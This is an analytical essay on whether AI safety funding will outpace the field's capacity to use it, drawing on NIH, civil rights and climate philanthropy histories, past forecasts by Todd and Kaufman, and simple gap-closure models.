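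China has a stricter version of the problem. Todd knew of promising projects there that only Chinese citizens can fund, so foreign donors couldn't close the gap however much money they had.

Some projects lack founders as well as money. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, Muehlhauser listed policy work in neglected countries among the activities for which funders receive few promising applications. Before a donor can help, someone has to start a credible group that knows the local politics. Astralis may be able to support such founders more easily than a US-based funder could. But if its donors are mostly American, it will solve only part of the problem.

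### Watchdogs and company-linked money

An organisation that tests or criticises AI companies has a reason to avoid their money, because it may find it harder to publish a damaging result if its staff's salaries depend on the company's success. Critics compare this to a drug company paying the institute that evaluates its drugs. Even if the researchers are honest, the institute becomes less able to announce that a drug doesn't work. Donors can also shape a field without pressuring anyone, by funding the groups whose approach they already like.

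METR shows that a watchdog can refuse company donations and still grow. Todd noted in 2024 that METR had not received Open Philanthropy money recently and that its computing costs were rising fast. By September 2026 it had announced $71 million of new commitments in six months, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*. METR does accept free use of the companies' models for testing, and it could hardly do its work without that.

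Protos reported an allegation by the writer Kevin Bass that METR depends on Moskovitz's fortune, which includes Anthropic shares, and that this compromises its reviews of Anthropic. Protos did not check the allegation. Moskovitz replied that he does not personally benefit from the shares, and Berger said that the shares did not go to Coefficient Giving itself. Forbes put the holding at up to 0.8% of Anthropic, which would be worth as much as $12 billion at the offer price.

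Moskovitz's answer deals with personal profit, but a higher Anthropic share price still leaves more money for the causes he supports. This indirect link is much weaker than a payment from Anthropic, and most of Good Ventures' wealth came from Facebook. Coefficient Giving also has influence in the press as the main funder of Transformer, which has reported critically on Anthropic's donations and on the groups that campaign for AI safety.

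How much money a watchdog can raise depends on which donors it refuses. If it refuses only companies and their executives, it can still apply to most of the funders on Manifund's list. If it also refuses donors with large holdings in AI companies, it loses the OpenAI Foundation and probably Good Ventures, which together account for about two-thirds of the giving forecast for 2026. It would also have to refuse most donations from Anthropic's staff, so its budget could shrink relative to the field's as total funding grows.

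Government funding is an alternative to company money, but it sometimes includes it. OpenAI alone supplied £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million. The UK AI Security Institute ran the selection, which keeps the companies at some distance from the researchers, but a group that wanted no company money would have had to look elsewhere.

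## What happened when other fields grew quickly

AI safety has grown only once, so its history can't show what would have happened with more money, fewer applicants or different donors. Studies of medical research, the civil rights movement and climate change can help, because they measured how fast scientists changed topic or how fast funders took up a cause. None of these cases closely resembles AI safety. Most of the studies also had no control group, so they are a better guide to the direction of an effect than to its size.

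### Paying scientists to change topic

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, usually lets scientists propose their own topics, but it also sets money aside for particular topics and invites applications. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) used these invitations to estimate how much money it takes to get a scientist to change topics. Myers used an algorithm to measure how similar each invitation was to scientists' earlier papers, giving most weight to rare terms that appeared often in both. Myers then estimated how the decision to apply depended on that similarity, the money on offer and the likely number of competitors.

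Moving a scientist by one standard deviation in similarity took a fourfold increase in funding, or an extra $1 million a year, according to the abstract of an early draft reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). That implies starting funding of about $330,000 a year.

One standard deviation is a small move. In the paper's online appendix, Myers describes a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. A dengue vaccine trial in monkeys would be a close next project, while a vaccine against SIV, a relative of HIV that infects monkeys, would be an average one. The virologist would need the fourfold increase to choose SIV over dengue.

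Similarity to past work also mattered much more than money. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity affected the chance of applying about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile.

The $1 million figure doesn't apply to AI safety. A single piece of biomedical equipment often costs more than $100,000, whereas a machine-learning researcher can start studying safety with the computers and models they already use. The NIH also tends to issue these invitations for topics that scientists have neglected, so it probably has to pay more than usual.

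As in other fields, researchers will probably move first into the AI safety topics closest to their existing work. The AI safety papers Silva collected fit this prediction, since most were close to ordinary machine-learning research and very few were about problems such as deceptive AI or biological risks. Funders who want more work on those neglected subjects may have to pay well above the usual rate.

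Paying more can still be worthwhile. The 2018 draft found that the costs and benefits of targeted research were about the same as those of research on topics scientists chose. The published version was more positive because the scientists who applied for targeted grants were more productive, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

Researchers also change fields for reasons other than money. Myers cites studies by Azoulay and colleagues, who found that after a researcher's early death, scientists from neighbouring fields moved into that researcher's field. One explanation is that newcomers then faced less competition and fewer gatekeepers.

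### The pivot penalty and the rush into COVID-19 research

Many scientists switch to a problem they think is urgent without waiting for a better offer. *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2021) found that researchers in every field made large jumps into COVID-19 work soon after the virus appeared. Machine-learning researchers took about a year after ChatGPT's release to produce many more safety papers, so the pandemic response was probably faster. But the pandemic affected every scientist's daily life at once, and governments were paying for research on it.

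The team's final paper, *The pivot penalty in research* (Nature, 2025), measures how far 25.8 million scientific papers from 1970 to 2015 and 1.7 million US patents from 1985 to 2015 were from their authors' earlier work. Nature Asia (2025) reports that the further researchers moved, the harder they found it to publish, the fewer citations they received, and the less likely they were to write a paper in the top 5% by citations. Patents showed a similar pattern.

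COVID-19 papers had a high impact on average because so many people wanted information about the disease. Among these papers, too, impact was lower the further the authors had moved from their earlier research. A fashionable subject can therefore make newcomers' work look successful even when they are at a disadvantage.

This is a reason not to treat the ninefold rise in AI safety papers as a ninefold rise in good research. The penalty should be small for someone who already studies language models and larger for a physicist or an economist. Citations are an imperfect measure of value. A newcomer's paper may solve a neglected problem and still get few citations because few people work on that problem.

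*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that people who change disciplines are at a disadvantage as early as PhD admissions. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline appeared to remove about three-quarters of that disadvantage, though the study describes this evidence as suggestive. AI safety employers rely on trusted references in much the same way.

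The few outsiders admitted to PhD programs were less likely to graduate than other students and no more likely to produce exceptional research. If admissions committees were simply prejudiced against outsiders, those they admitted would have cleared a higher bar, and we would expect them to do better than other students. Their results suggest the committees had some reason for caution, although a department that gives newcomers too little support would produce the same results. A PhD is also a much longer test than most AI safety jobs, and many operations and management roles don't require research training.

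### The doubling of the NIH budget

Between 1998 and 2003 the US government doubled the NIH's budget. A bipartisan group in Congress had wanted to double it over ten years, at about 7% a year, but the Clinton administration chose five years, at 15% a year. The Bush administration completed the doubling and then held the budget roughly flat, so inflation began to reduce its value.

In *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (2009), Freeman and Van Reenen studied how rapid growth in NIH funding affected scientists' careers. Researchers submitted more proposals when the NIH offered more and larger grants. When it later cut the number of awards, they again submitted more, because each person now needed several attempts to win one. That left reviewers with more work just as the money stopped growing. Success rates fell, and young scientists whom universities had hired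 during the boom had to compete for grants with everyone else.

*Be Careful What You Wish For*, an article by the same economists in *Issues in Science and Technology*, adds that the doubling did not seem to produce a dramatic increase in high-quality research. That judgement is less certain than the account of what happened to applicants, because nobody knows what medical research would have looked like without the doubling.

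A made-up example shows why a budget that merely stops growing can cause so much trouble. Suppose a funder starts with 100 active grants, each paying $1 million a year for four years. Each year, it can replace the grants that expire and add as many more as budget growth covers. The budget doubles over five years and then stays flat, and applications grow in proportion to it.

| Year | Budget | Applications | New grants | Success rate |
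|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100M | 100 | 25 | 25% |
| 1 | $115M | 115 | 40 | 35% |
| 2 | $132M | 132 | 42 | 32% |
| 3 | $152M | 152 | 45 | 30% |
| 4 | $174M | 174 | 47 | 27% |
| 5 | $200M | 200 | 66 | 33% |
| 6 | $200M | 200 | 42 | 21% |

In year 6 the funder has as much money as the year before, but it has already promised most of it to existing grantees. The number of new grants falls by more than a third, and applicants face worse odds than before the doubling. The real situation was even harder, because people hired during the boom kept applying and inflation reduced the budget's value.

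Coefficient Giving would avoid part of this problem because it counts multi-year grants up front, so old promises don't use up the next year's budget. Its grantees still face a risk when their grants end, because organisations that expanded on three-year grants in 2026 will all need renewals around 2029, with more staff to pay. The field's funding is also growing much faster than the NIH's did, which would make a sudden stop more painful.

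Freeman and Van Reenen recommend steady growth towards a long-term target and bridge funding to carry researchers through a sudden change. They also favour younger researchers over older ones with equally good proposals, because the young have longer to use what they learn. That argument assumes a remaining career of 20 years or so, so it is weaker for a donor who expects transformative AI within a few years and mainly wants results soon.

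### Foundations and the civil rights movement

In the 1970s the sociologists John McCarthy and Mayer Zald argued that professional organisations and outside money explained much of the growth in American activism during the 1960s. In "Channeling Black Insurgency" (1986), J. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert tested this idea on the civil rights movement by comparing newspaper reports of its activities with funding records. *Organizational Issues* (2014), a set of university lecture slides, summarises their findings.

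People organised and protested before the outside money arrived. Funders then favoured the more moderate organisations, especially after the mid-1960s, and reduced their support after 1973, by which time protest had died down. Jenkins and Eckert concluded that the money had made organisations more moderate. But it did not seem to distract the wider movement from its more militant aims.

The slides also describe a 1984 study by Herbert Haines, who tracked the income of Black organisations from 1950 to 1970. Funding rose for the movement as a whole and for moderate groups in particular. Haines thought that militant groups had helped the moderates by making donors worry about the alternative. This is plausible, but moderate groups were also winning court cases and getting laws passed in those years, and donors may have been rewarding that success.

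The Ford Foundation, then the largest in the United States, shows how quickly one funder could change. The Rockefeller Archive Center reports that grants relating to African Americans rose from 2.5% of Ford's domestic programme spending to 40% between 1965 and 1970. Ford's president, McGeorge Bundy, announced the new priority in August 1966, about six and a half years after the student sit-ins began in early 1960. Part of the delay was internal, as staff had treated race as a forbidden subject under Bundy's predecessor.

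Ford's largest grants went to the National Urban League, founded in 1910, and the NAACP, which had won the Supreme Court case against school segregation. By 1970 the Urban League was receiving just over $4 million a year. Christopher Edley, Ford's first Black programme officer, had visited the newer protest groups in 1965 and decided that none of them could provide steady leadership for the movement. Other staff wanted to strengthen moderates as a counterweight to Black Power. Both reasons led to the same grants, so we can't tell from the grants alone which mattered more.

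AI safety's main donors, Good Ventures and Jaan Tallinn, were worried about AI long before most of the public, and they aren't paying to calm a movement that frightens them. The preference for groups with a long record is more likely to carry over to AI safety, because it doesn't depend on a donor's politics. New donors who know little about the field will probably start with organisations they have heard of.

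Even cautious grants can provoke a political reaction. In 1967 the Ford Foundation gave $475,000 to the Cleveland chapter of the Congress of Racial Equality, a more militant group, partly to register voters in Black neighbourhoods. The grant made the front page of the New York Times, and in 1969 the foundation's president, McGeorge Bundy, had to defend it before Congress. The tax law Congress passed that year created many of the limits that still keep foundations such as Good Ventures out of election campaigns.

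### Climate philanthropy

Climate change is the closest recent example of a large cause whose funding grew fast. ClimateWorks, a foundation that makes climate grants and advises other funders, has published estimates of climate giving since 2020. The table shows foundation grants for climate mitigation (efforts to reduce emissions). *Funding trends 2024* (Esmaeili, Janik and colleagues, 2024) provides the amounts for 2019 to 2023, and *Giving to climate change mitigation has doubled since 2020* (Menon and Dooley, 2026) provides the amount for 2024.

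| Year | Foundation giving | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1.7B | – |
| 2020 | $2.3B | +35% |
| 2021 | $3.4B | +48% |
| 2022 | $4.2B | +24% |
| 2023 | $4.8B | +14% |
| 2024 | $6.0B | +25% |

Menon and Dooley put the growth in 2024 at 30%, which implies that ClimateWorks has lowered its figure for 2023. Early estimates for 2022 changed more. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Climate Giving Flatlined in 2022, but Foundation Giving Rose Slightly* (2023) reported that grants grew 12% in 2022, half the rate in the table.

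Individuals also give a lot to climate causes, but their donations are harder to count. ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026) estimates that foundations and individuals together gave between $11.7 billion and $18.4 billion in 2024. That was about 2.1% of all philanthropy, the first time the share had passed 2%.

Widespread concern doesn't guarantee that a cause will get a large share of donors' money. Governments agreed on a United Nations climate treaty in 1992, but in 2019 climate change still received less than 2% of charitable giving. Esmaeili and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of people around the world wanted their leaders to do more about climate change. That concern certainly arose well before 2019, but one survey doesn't show when, so these figures can't show exactly how long money took to follow it.

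Giving also depends on donors' finances. In 2022 climate donations from individuals fell and total giving was flat, although the problem had not become less serious. Technology shares fell that year, and AI safety's small funders ran short of money soon afterwards. Donors who hold Anthropic shares could also cut back if those shares lost value, however worried they are about AI.

New donors played a bigger part in climate philanthropy than they have so far in AI safety. ClimateWorks' second annual report attributed a 14% rise in total climate giving in 2020 to new donors and new commitments, according to Devex. The Doerr family announced a $1 billion gift to Stanford in 2022, and the Rockefeller Foundation committed $1 billion over five years in 2023. This suggests newly interested donors can add a lot once a cause is well established. But climate donors already had thousands of organisations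 to choose from, and many climate projects, such as clean electricity and protecting forests, are easier to understand than alignment research.

Rapid growth did not close some old funding gaps. From 2019 to 2023, foundation funding for climate work rose by 173% in Africa, 160% in Latin America, and 220% in Asia and Oceania outside China, India and Indonesia. But together these regions received only 20% of the money that foundations directed to a single country or region, compared with 60% for the United States and Europe. In 2024 the American and European share was above 70%, and Menon said the gap had grown.

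AI safety grantmakers will recognize Menon's explanation. Foundations have few staff who can assess projects in unfamiliar countries, and they know of few groups to fund there. Some boards restrict where money can go, cross-border grants bring legal costs, and funders doubt that local groups could use much more money. ClimateWorks works with regional foundations that know local groups, so it has an interest in recommending those foundations as the solution. Still, its own figures show that more total funding didn't fix the problem by itself.

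### Do people move before money?

Jenkins and Abigail Halcli studied grants to social movements from 1953 to 1990 and concluded that foundation money usually follows activism (quoted in Barker 2010, *Elite Philanthropy, SNCC, And The Civil Rights Movement*). They found one notable exception, the consumer rights movement.

Barker, a critic of large foundations, thinks they influenced the timing of protest more than this suggests. In 1953, two years before the Montgomery bus boycott, foundations made four grants to social movements, totaling $85,700. Some of that money went to the Highlander Center in Tennessee, which later trained civil rights leaders. Highlander received $4,000 from foundations in 1957 and more than $73,000 the following year. So funding started small and grew much larger once the movement was visible. AI safety funding has followed a similar path, from a small grant round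 in 2015 to commitments of over $1 billion in 2026.

In the NIH doubling, the government raised the budget first, and researchers responded with more applications. The NIH could move first because it already had grant staff and thousands of laboratories to fund. Freeman and Van Reenen also mention the surge in American research spending associated with the Soviet satellite Sputnik. They date the increase from 1956, so some of it must have begun before the public alarm over Sputnik's launch in October 1957.

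Governments and large existing funders can therefore respond before researchers do, while donors new to a cause usually respond later. AI safety now has both kinds of funder. Coefficient Giving can raise its spending within a year, but most new Anthropic donors will probably need one to three years after their lockup ends.

### Do established groups get most of the money?

Ford and the climate foundations both gave most to groups and places they already knew. In medical research, young researchers struggled most when funding stopped growing. Funders' politics can't explain all of this. Judging an unfamiliar applicant is also risky, and a long record or a trusted reference reduces that risk.

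There are exceptions. The Ford Foundation funded the Cleveland chapter of the Congress of Racial Equality, and Jenkins and Eckert found that some foundations gave to militant groups apparently to support them rather than to make them more moderate. Climate funders also took up new subjects. Their fastest-growing sector between 2019 and 2023 was methane and other "super pollutants", which had previously received little funding.

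Funders can also change an established group's priorities. Megan Ming Francis, a political scientist whose work the Rockefeller Archive Center describes, argues that money from the Garland Fund shifted the NAACP's focus from campaigning against lynching in the 1920s to education over the next two decades. She calls this "movement capture". Jenkins and Eckert found a weaker effect in the 1960s, when the civil rights movement as a whole kept its own agenda. One difference is that the NAACP depended heavily on a single funder. Many AI safety groups also depend heavily on one funder, Coefficient Giving, so a change in its priorities could redirect much of the field's research even if no researcher changes their mind.

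## Predictions that the gap will close or persist

Forecasts of the balance between money and talent in AI safety have a mixed record. In 2021 one analyst expected a surplus of money to last at least five years, but it disappeared within a year and a half. In 2024 the same analyst expected new donors to enter and the most pressing gaps to shrink. Funding rose steeply, but most of the publicly traceable money came from the field's longtime donors.

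### The talent gap of 2015

Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours argued in *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015) that money was not the main problem. He counted a cause as talent-constrained if one more paid worker with the right skills would achieve much more than a donation equal to that worker's salary. AI safety was one of his examples, because research centres at Oxford and Cambridge had just raised large grants and might struggle to fill the posts. Todd also knew of billionaires who wanted to fund safety researchers but thought there weren't enough good ones. He didn't expect higher salaries to help much, because the skills took years to learn and few people were interested.

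Todd thought the imbalance would grow over the next two to five years. Open Philanthropy seemed to be planning to raise its giving across all causes from tens of millions of dollars a year to hundreds of millions. He estimated that people who had taken well-paid jobs in order to donate would give about ten times as much within a couple of years. He saw nothing that would increase the number of capable workers as quickly. For the longer term, he argued that any donor's money can fill a funding gap, while a trusted team takes years to build.

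He was right about Open Philanthropy, whose grants rose from about $30 million a year in 2014–2015 to $200–300 million by 2017. He was probably too optimistic about other donors. Looking back in 2021, he thought giving through several other groups in the movement had more than doubled in five years, well short of tenfold. The main claim held up for at least four years. In a 2019 survey, effective altruism organisations rated their shortage of talent at 3 out of 5 and their shortage of money at 1.

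However, the word "talent" caused confusion. 80,000 Hours' *Think twice before talking about talent gaps* accepted part of the blame and explained that fields lack specific skills, but rarely talent in general. Consistent with this, AI safety employers now report hundreds of applicants for junior posts and few people able to supervise them.

### The surplus of 2021

Todd estimated in *Is effective altruism growing?* (80,000 Hours, July 2021) that donors had committed about $46 billion to effective altruism's causes, including AI safety. Committed money had grown by about 37% a year since 2015, while the number of active members had recently grown by 10% to 20% a year. Todd concluded that the movement had more money than its people could spend well, which he called a funding overhang, and expected this to last at least five more years.

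He illustrated the surplus with made-up round numbers, shown in the first two columns below. The third column repeats his calculation with two-thirds less money.

| | 2015 | 2021 | 2021, after losing two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed money | $10B | $50B | $16.7B |
| Yearly income at 2% | $200M | $1,000M | $333M |
| People | 2,500 | 7,500 | 7,500 |
| Cost of employing 30% of them at $100,000 each | $75M | $225M | $225M |
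| Surplus per year | $125M | $775M | $108M |

More than a third of the $46 billion belonged to the founders of FTX. Todd warned that FTX could easily lose 80% of its value, and he thought technology shares and cryptocurrencies were fairly likely to crash in the short term. But expectations kept rising. 80,000 Hours' *Effective altruism and the current funding situation* (2022) put Sam Bankman-Fried's wealth at $24 billion that May and said he intended to give away essentially all of it.

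Doubts about the funding surplus appeared before FTX collapsed in November 2022. The August issue of the newsletter *Monthly Overload of EA* (2022) listed a post by Todd called "Let's stop saying 'funding overhang'". The newsletter also reported that GiveWell no longer expected to have enough money for all the cost-effective work it would find. In *My updates after FTX*, written mostly in January 2023, Todd estimated that the movement's capital had fallen by about two-thirds and that an extra dollar was worth twice as much as before. Open Philanthropy estimated that about 45% of recent grants aimed at the long-term future would not clear its new funding bar. In May, 80,000 Hours (2023) removed founding a new project from its list of top career paths, partly because money was scarcer and partly because so many people had already founded one.

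Falling asset prices explain only part of Todd's mistake. He also assumed that the stock of committed wealth was the best guide to what a movement could spend. His figures showed donors giving about $420 million a year, roughly 1% of what they had committed. The money reaching projects had grown by 21% a year, about as fast as the number of people who could use it. As the last column of the table shows, his method would have shown a surplus even after the crash. Yet in 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund was putting on hold grants that its managers had already judged worth making.

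Forecasts based on the value of Anthropic shares have the same weakness. Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* reports that the shares fell below their offer price within a week of the IPO. Even if they recover, nobody has to give the money away by a particular date.

The temporary surplus also raised demand for funding after it ended. People had left well-paid jobs to start AI safety organisations when FTX's money was available, and they still needed funding when it was gone. A participant in a later discussion guessed that perhaps hundreds of people had made career decisions they would not have made without FTX's money.

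The five years covered by Todd's forecast ended in July 2026. By then Coefficient Giving again had more money than its staff could give away, so the forecast was correct at the end of the period, though it had not been correct throughout.

### Todd's 2024 forecast, two years on

Todd's next forecast, in December 2024, was more cautious. After helping to evaluate applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, he wrote that funding had not kept pace with the field's growth since ChatGPT. He expected more donors to enter as AI safety became more mainstream, and thought the most pressing gaps would "probably" be better covered in a couple of years. He gave no figures and said he was pretty uncertain.

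Total funding rose even more than his wording suggests. For example, Coefficient Giving is on course to commit about six times as much in 2026 as in 2024.

As far as outsiders can tell, new donors supplied little of that increase. By Manifund's figures, long-standing funders account for most of the growth in 2026 and the OpenAI Foundation for about a fifth, though the foundation's amount is a guess. Todd's example of a new donor was the Navigation Fund, set up by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb. Its grants, which cover several causes, grew from $4 million in its first year to over $60 million by 2025.

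The expectation of new donors may still have increased funding. Coefficient Giving is spending existing money to enlarge the field partly because it expects them. Todd's post had a similar small effect. One reader replied that it had convinced them to sell an extra $200,000 of their OpenAI shares so they could donate quickly.

To judge whether the gaps closed, we can look at the groups Todd suggested funding.

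| Group Todd named in 2024 | Evidence since then |
|---|---|
| METR | Announced $71M of new commitments in six months of 2026 |
| MATS | Now has room for about 360 fellows a year, but could use $10M more in May 2026, according to Scott Alexander |
| Tarbell | Could also use $10M more in May 2026, according to Alexander |
| SecureBio | Evaluators would have given it $950,000 more in 2025 |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Evaluators would have given it $840,000 more in 2025 |
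| Non-trivial, which works with school pupils | Could still use more money in 2025 |

METR's funding gap has clearly narrowed, and MATS has been able to expand. Much of the evidence on the other organizations dates from 2025, before the largest increase in funding, so some of their gaps may have closed since. The Action Fund's gap probably hasn't closed, because most of the new money is charitable and can't easily be used for political work. Todd was right about the total and partly right about the gaps. He may yet be right about new donors being the source, but in 2026 most of the traceable money still came from existing donors.

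### Giving before the Anthropic donors arrive

In December 2025, Jeff Kaufman, who works in biosecurity, made a related argument for donating early. Many Anthropic employees shared his outlook on charity and might soon be rich. He thought their giving could add billions of dollars at the $300 billion valuation then under discussion. Projects take time to grow, so he concluded that money given before theirs arrived would do much more good than money given afterward.

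In his example, other donors give a charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, and someone has $200,000 to add. Giving it all now brings the totals to $1.2 million this year and $10 million next year. Splitting it evenly brings them to $1.1 million and $10.1 million. The second $100,000 adds about 9% to the charity's money if given this year but only 1% if given next year.

The argument holds only if much more money arrives later and goes to the same projects, and if those projects can't expand instantly when it arrives. Kaufman acknowledged that Anthropic could fail, that a listing could take a long time, or that its employees could prefer other causes. One reader estimated a 50% chance that Anthropic would never list.

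Anthropic listed about seven months earlier than a prediction market's median estimate of June 2027, and at five times the valuation Kaufman used. He was right to expect a delay, because the lockup still prevents employees from selling most of their shares.

But money was scarce for less time than a donor watching only Anthropic would have expected. Another reader had objected that giving early would have little advantage, because big funders should already have been moving money into the years when it would do most good. Coefficient Giving then did roughly that. By Manifund's estimates, total AI safety funding more than tripled in 2026. If the value of an extra dollar falls in proportion to the total, a dollar given in 2025 did about 3.2 times as much good as one given in 2026. That is a large advantage, but it came from an existing funder's decision to spend faster. Better AI models also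 made some safety experiments more useful, which favours giving later.

Kaufman's reasoning still applies to a donor deciding in December 2026, because most of the Anthropic money that reaches the field this decade will probably arrive in 2028 or later. It applies less to projects that Anthropic's donors are unlikely to support, because those will be short of money later too, so there is less reason to hurry to fund them.

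### A simple model of the gap

A funding gap depends on two growth rates. Call the money that projects above the funding bar could use *D*, growing at rate *d* a year, and the money actually paid out *M*, growing at rate *m*. After *t* years:

Gap = *D*(1 + *d*)ᵗ − *M*(1 + *m*)ᵗ

The numbers below are illustrative. Demand starts at 100 and grows by 40% a year. Money starts at 70 and grows by either 60% or 25%.

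| Year | Demand | Money at 60% | Gap | Money at 25% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 70 | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| 1 | 140 | 112 | 28 | 87.5 | 52.5 |
| 2 | 196 | 179 | 17 | 109 | 87 |
| 3 | 274 | 287 | None | 137 | 138 |

If funding grows at 60% a year, the gap closes after ln(100/70) ÷ ln(1.6/1.4), or about 2.7 years. If it grows at 25%, the gap never closes, even though funding nearly doubles in three years. In the faster case, the gap barely changes in the first year, so an observer at that point could easily conclude that the extra money wasn't helping.

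Small changes to the assumptions make a big difference.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| None (money grows 60% a year) | Closes after 2.7 years |
| Money stays flat for one year, then grows 60% a year | Closes after 6.2 years |
| Every extra $4 paid out creates $1 of new demand | Closes after 4.5 years |
| Money grows 25% a year, except that it triples in year 3 | Closed in years 3 and 4, open again in year 5 |

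A one-year delay in funding growth postpones the date the gap closes by three and a half years, because demand grows by 40% during that year and funding then gains on demand by only about 14% a year. It therefore matters whether Anthropic's donors start looking for advisers before or after their lockup ends.

Grants for fellowships create demand for more grants when the graduates apply for funding of their own, as many MATS graduates did in 2023. If each extra dollar led to at least a dollar in new applications that met funders' bar, extra money could never close the gap.

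The last row is closest to what might happen after a stock market listing. A single jump in funding closes the gap for a while, but the gap returns if funding then goes back to growing more slowly than demand.

Nobody measures demand above a funding bar, so we can't put real numbers into the whole formula. But Manifund's estimates imply that funding grew by about 225% in 2026. If funders had met 70% of demand in 2025, demand would have had to more than double in a year for any gap to remain. The number of technical staff at known organisations has grown by about 20% a year, and MATS's summer applications grew by 52% in the latest year. Funding for ordinary research projects is therefore probably catching up with demand. The main uncertainty is that many of the 2026 commitments cover several years, so the amount that reaches projects each year is growing more slowly than the commitments.

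### Why a gap might persist

One argument for a lasting funding shortage is that a larger field produces more applicants, but this holds only if enough of their projects meet funders' standards. If funders raise those standards, as Open Philanthropy did after FTX collapsed, the measured gap shrinks even though more people go without grants.

A different argument is about restrictions on what funders can support. *We need unhobbled donors*, published in spring 2026, predicted that a large amount of new money would arrive slowly and unevenly. It predicted that well-known groups such as METR would be funded while riskier work, including public campaigns and organisations representing workers or religious communities, would stay neglected. It also argued that existing large funders were not prepared to bring their spending forward quickly enough.

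METR's $71 million fits the first prediction, and the lockups fit the warning that money would arrive slowly. The claim about existing funders looks too pessimistic, given how quickly Coefficient Giving raised its commitments in 2026. The prediction about neglected work depends on whether new donors face the same restrictions as existing ones. Many will, because the same tax rules apply to them. But Anthropic and its chief executive have given to political groups, so the restrictions don't apply to all the new money.

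Advocates for political spending think this gap is already larger than any that remains in research. *if you want us to win; choose advocacy instead* points out that the AI industry spent over $100 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while the largest AI safety group that can lobby without limit spent $310,000. An essay in the newsletter The Counterfactual argues that research can't absorb billions of dollars but that media and politics could, because film studios, advertisers and campaign staff already exist. Barack Obama's 2012 re-election campaign alone cost $1.1 billion.

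However, a project that can spend money may still fall short of a funder's standards. The essay's example is a well-reviewed documentary about AI that sold only about 64,000 tickets in American cinemas. The author concludes that campaigners should make films for streaming services, where one about social media reached 100 million households. A sceptical funder could conclude that paying for a film is easier than getting people to watch it.

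The largest potential source of new demand for funding is research done by AI. Most safety projects need more people before they can use much more money, but projects that rely on AI agents can spend it on computing instead. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research proposed in *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety* that funders aim to spend between $1 billion and $50 billion a year on AI safety over the next two to three years. Ransohoff thought AI wealth could provide $37 billion to $100 billion a year for all causes combined, so the top of Hobbhahn's range would be at least half of that total.

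Hobbhahn would release the money in steps. A team might first receive $5 million for a year, including $3 million for computing, to build an automated system and show that spending more on it produces more safety. The team and the funder would agree in advance on a measure, such as the number of distinct, serious signs of misalignment that the system finds inside a model. If the results were good, the next grant would be $14 million, and the one after that $108 million, of which $100 million would pay for running the system. The last two grants could be only a few months apart. Ten projects at the final stage would cost over $1 billion, more than half of what Manifund expects the whole field to receive in 2026.

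Hobbhahn accepts that teams might improve their score without making AI safer, and thinks a funder should probably stop a project when that happens. A reader of Hobbhahn's post replied that $100 million is a noticeable share of the money available for reducing extreme AI risks, so a good score would have to mean solving a noticeable share of the problem. Others asked why the work shouldn't happen inside AI companies, which have the best models, and pointed out that grantmakers would have less time for other projects. Apollo could benefit from such a programme because it is building a product to monitor AI systems, one of the areas Hobbhahn recommends.

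This prediction depends on whether AI agents are good enough at safety research, and their abilities are changing quickly. In November 2025, *Ideas for how to spend very large amounts of money* guessed that human safety researchers could use about $100 million of computing a year, but judged that automating the research didn't yet work. AI agents do much more research now. Hobbhahn thinks they are most useful on tasks with a clear score, such as catching a misbehaving model, and found them surprisingly weak at coming up with new ideas. Funders could therefore see demand rise sharply for some kinds of safety research and change little for others.

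### When the shortage moves

A third group of forecasters expects money to become plentiful and some other shortage to limit the field. *Philanthropy needs ambitious projects immediately* (2026) expects AI wealth to add about $50 billion a year to charitable giving across all causes, with too few large projects ready to use it. This view is right only if money arrives faster than the field can train grantmakers, supervisors and founders, and if the field can't use the money to hire them quickly.

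Todd described much the same problem in 2021. He thought the movement most needed people who could think of large projects, run them, or decide which to fund. He would typically have preferred one more such person to an extra donor giving $3 million a year, and often to one giving $10 million. That advice has held up better than his forecast of a lasting surplus, although it was less useful in 2023, when money was short.

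Coefficient Giving's experience in 2026 supports this view, since it has more money than its staff can give out. Another analyst, writing before Anthropic's listing, estimated that almost $100 billion might eventually be available for AI safety, about 30 times what organisations in the field could use. The same analyst expected annual giving to rise from $1 billion to about $2 billion by the time Anthropic's shares became easy to sell. Manifund's estimate for 2026 is already close to $2 billion, even though the main lockup on share sales is still in force.

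The different shortages have opposite effects on the gap. A shortage of grantmakers widens it because less money gets paid out. If each grantmaker moved a fixed amount of money, payments would grow only as fast as the staff. At Coefficient Giving's recent hiring rate of at most 36% a year, payments would never catch up with demand growing at 40%. In practice, larger grants have let each grantmaker move much more money.

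A shortage of founders and supervisors shrinks the funding gap because it leaves fewer projects worth funding. The gap could therefore close while the field still lacks half the organisations it needs.

In PierreChuzeville's scenario model, a funding surplus is followed by a shortage. After the jump in 2028, yearly funding stays almost flat, while the amount the field can use well grows by almost half each year. About $20 billion has built up unspent by the end of 2032. By 2035 the field could use more than twice the yearly funding, so money would again be the main constraint.
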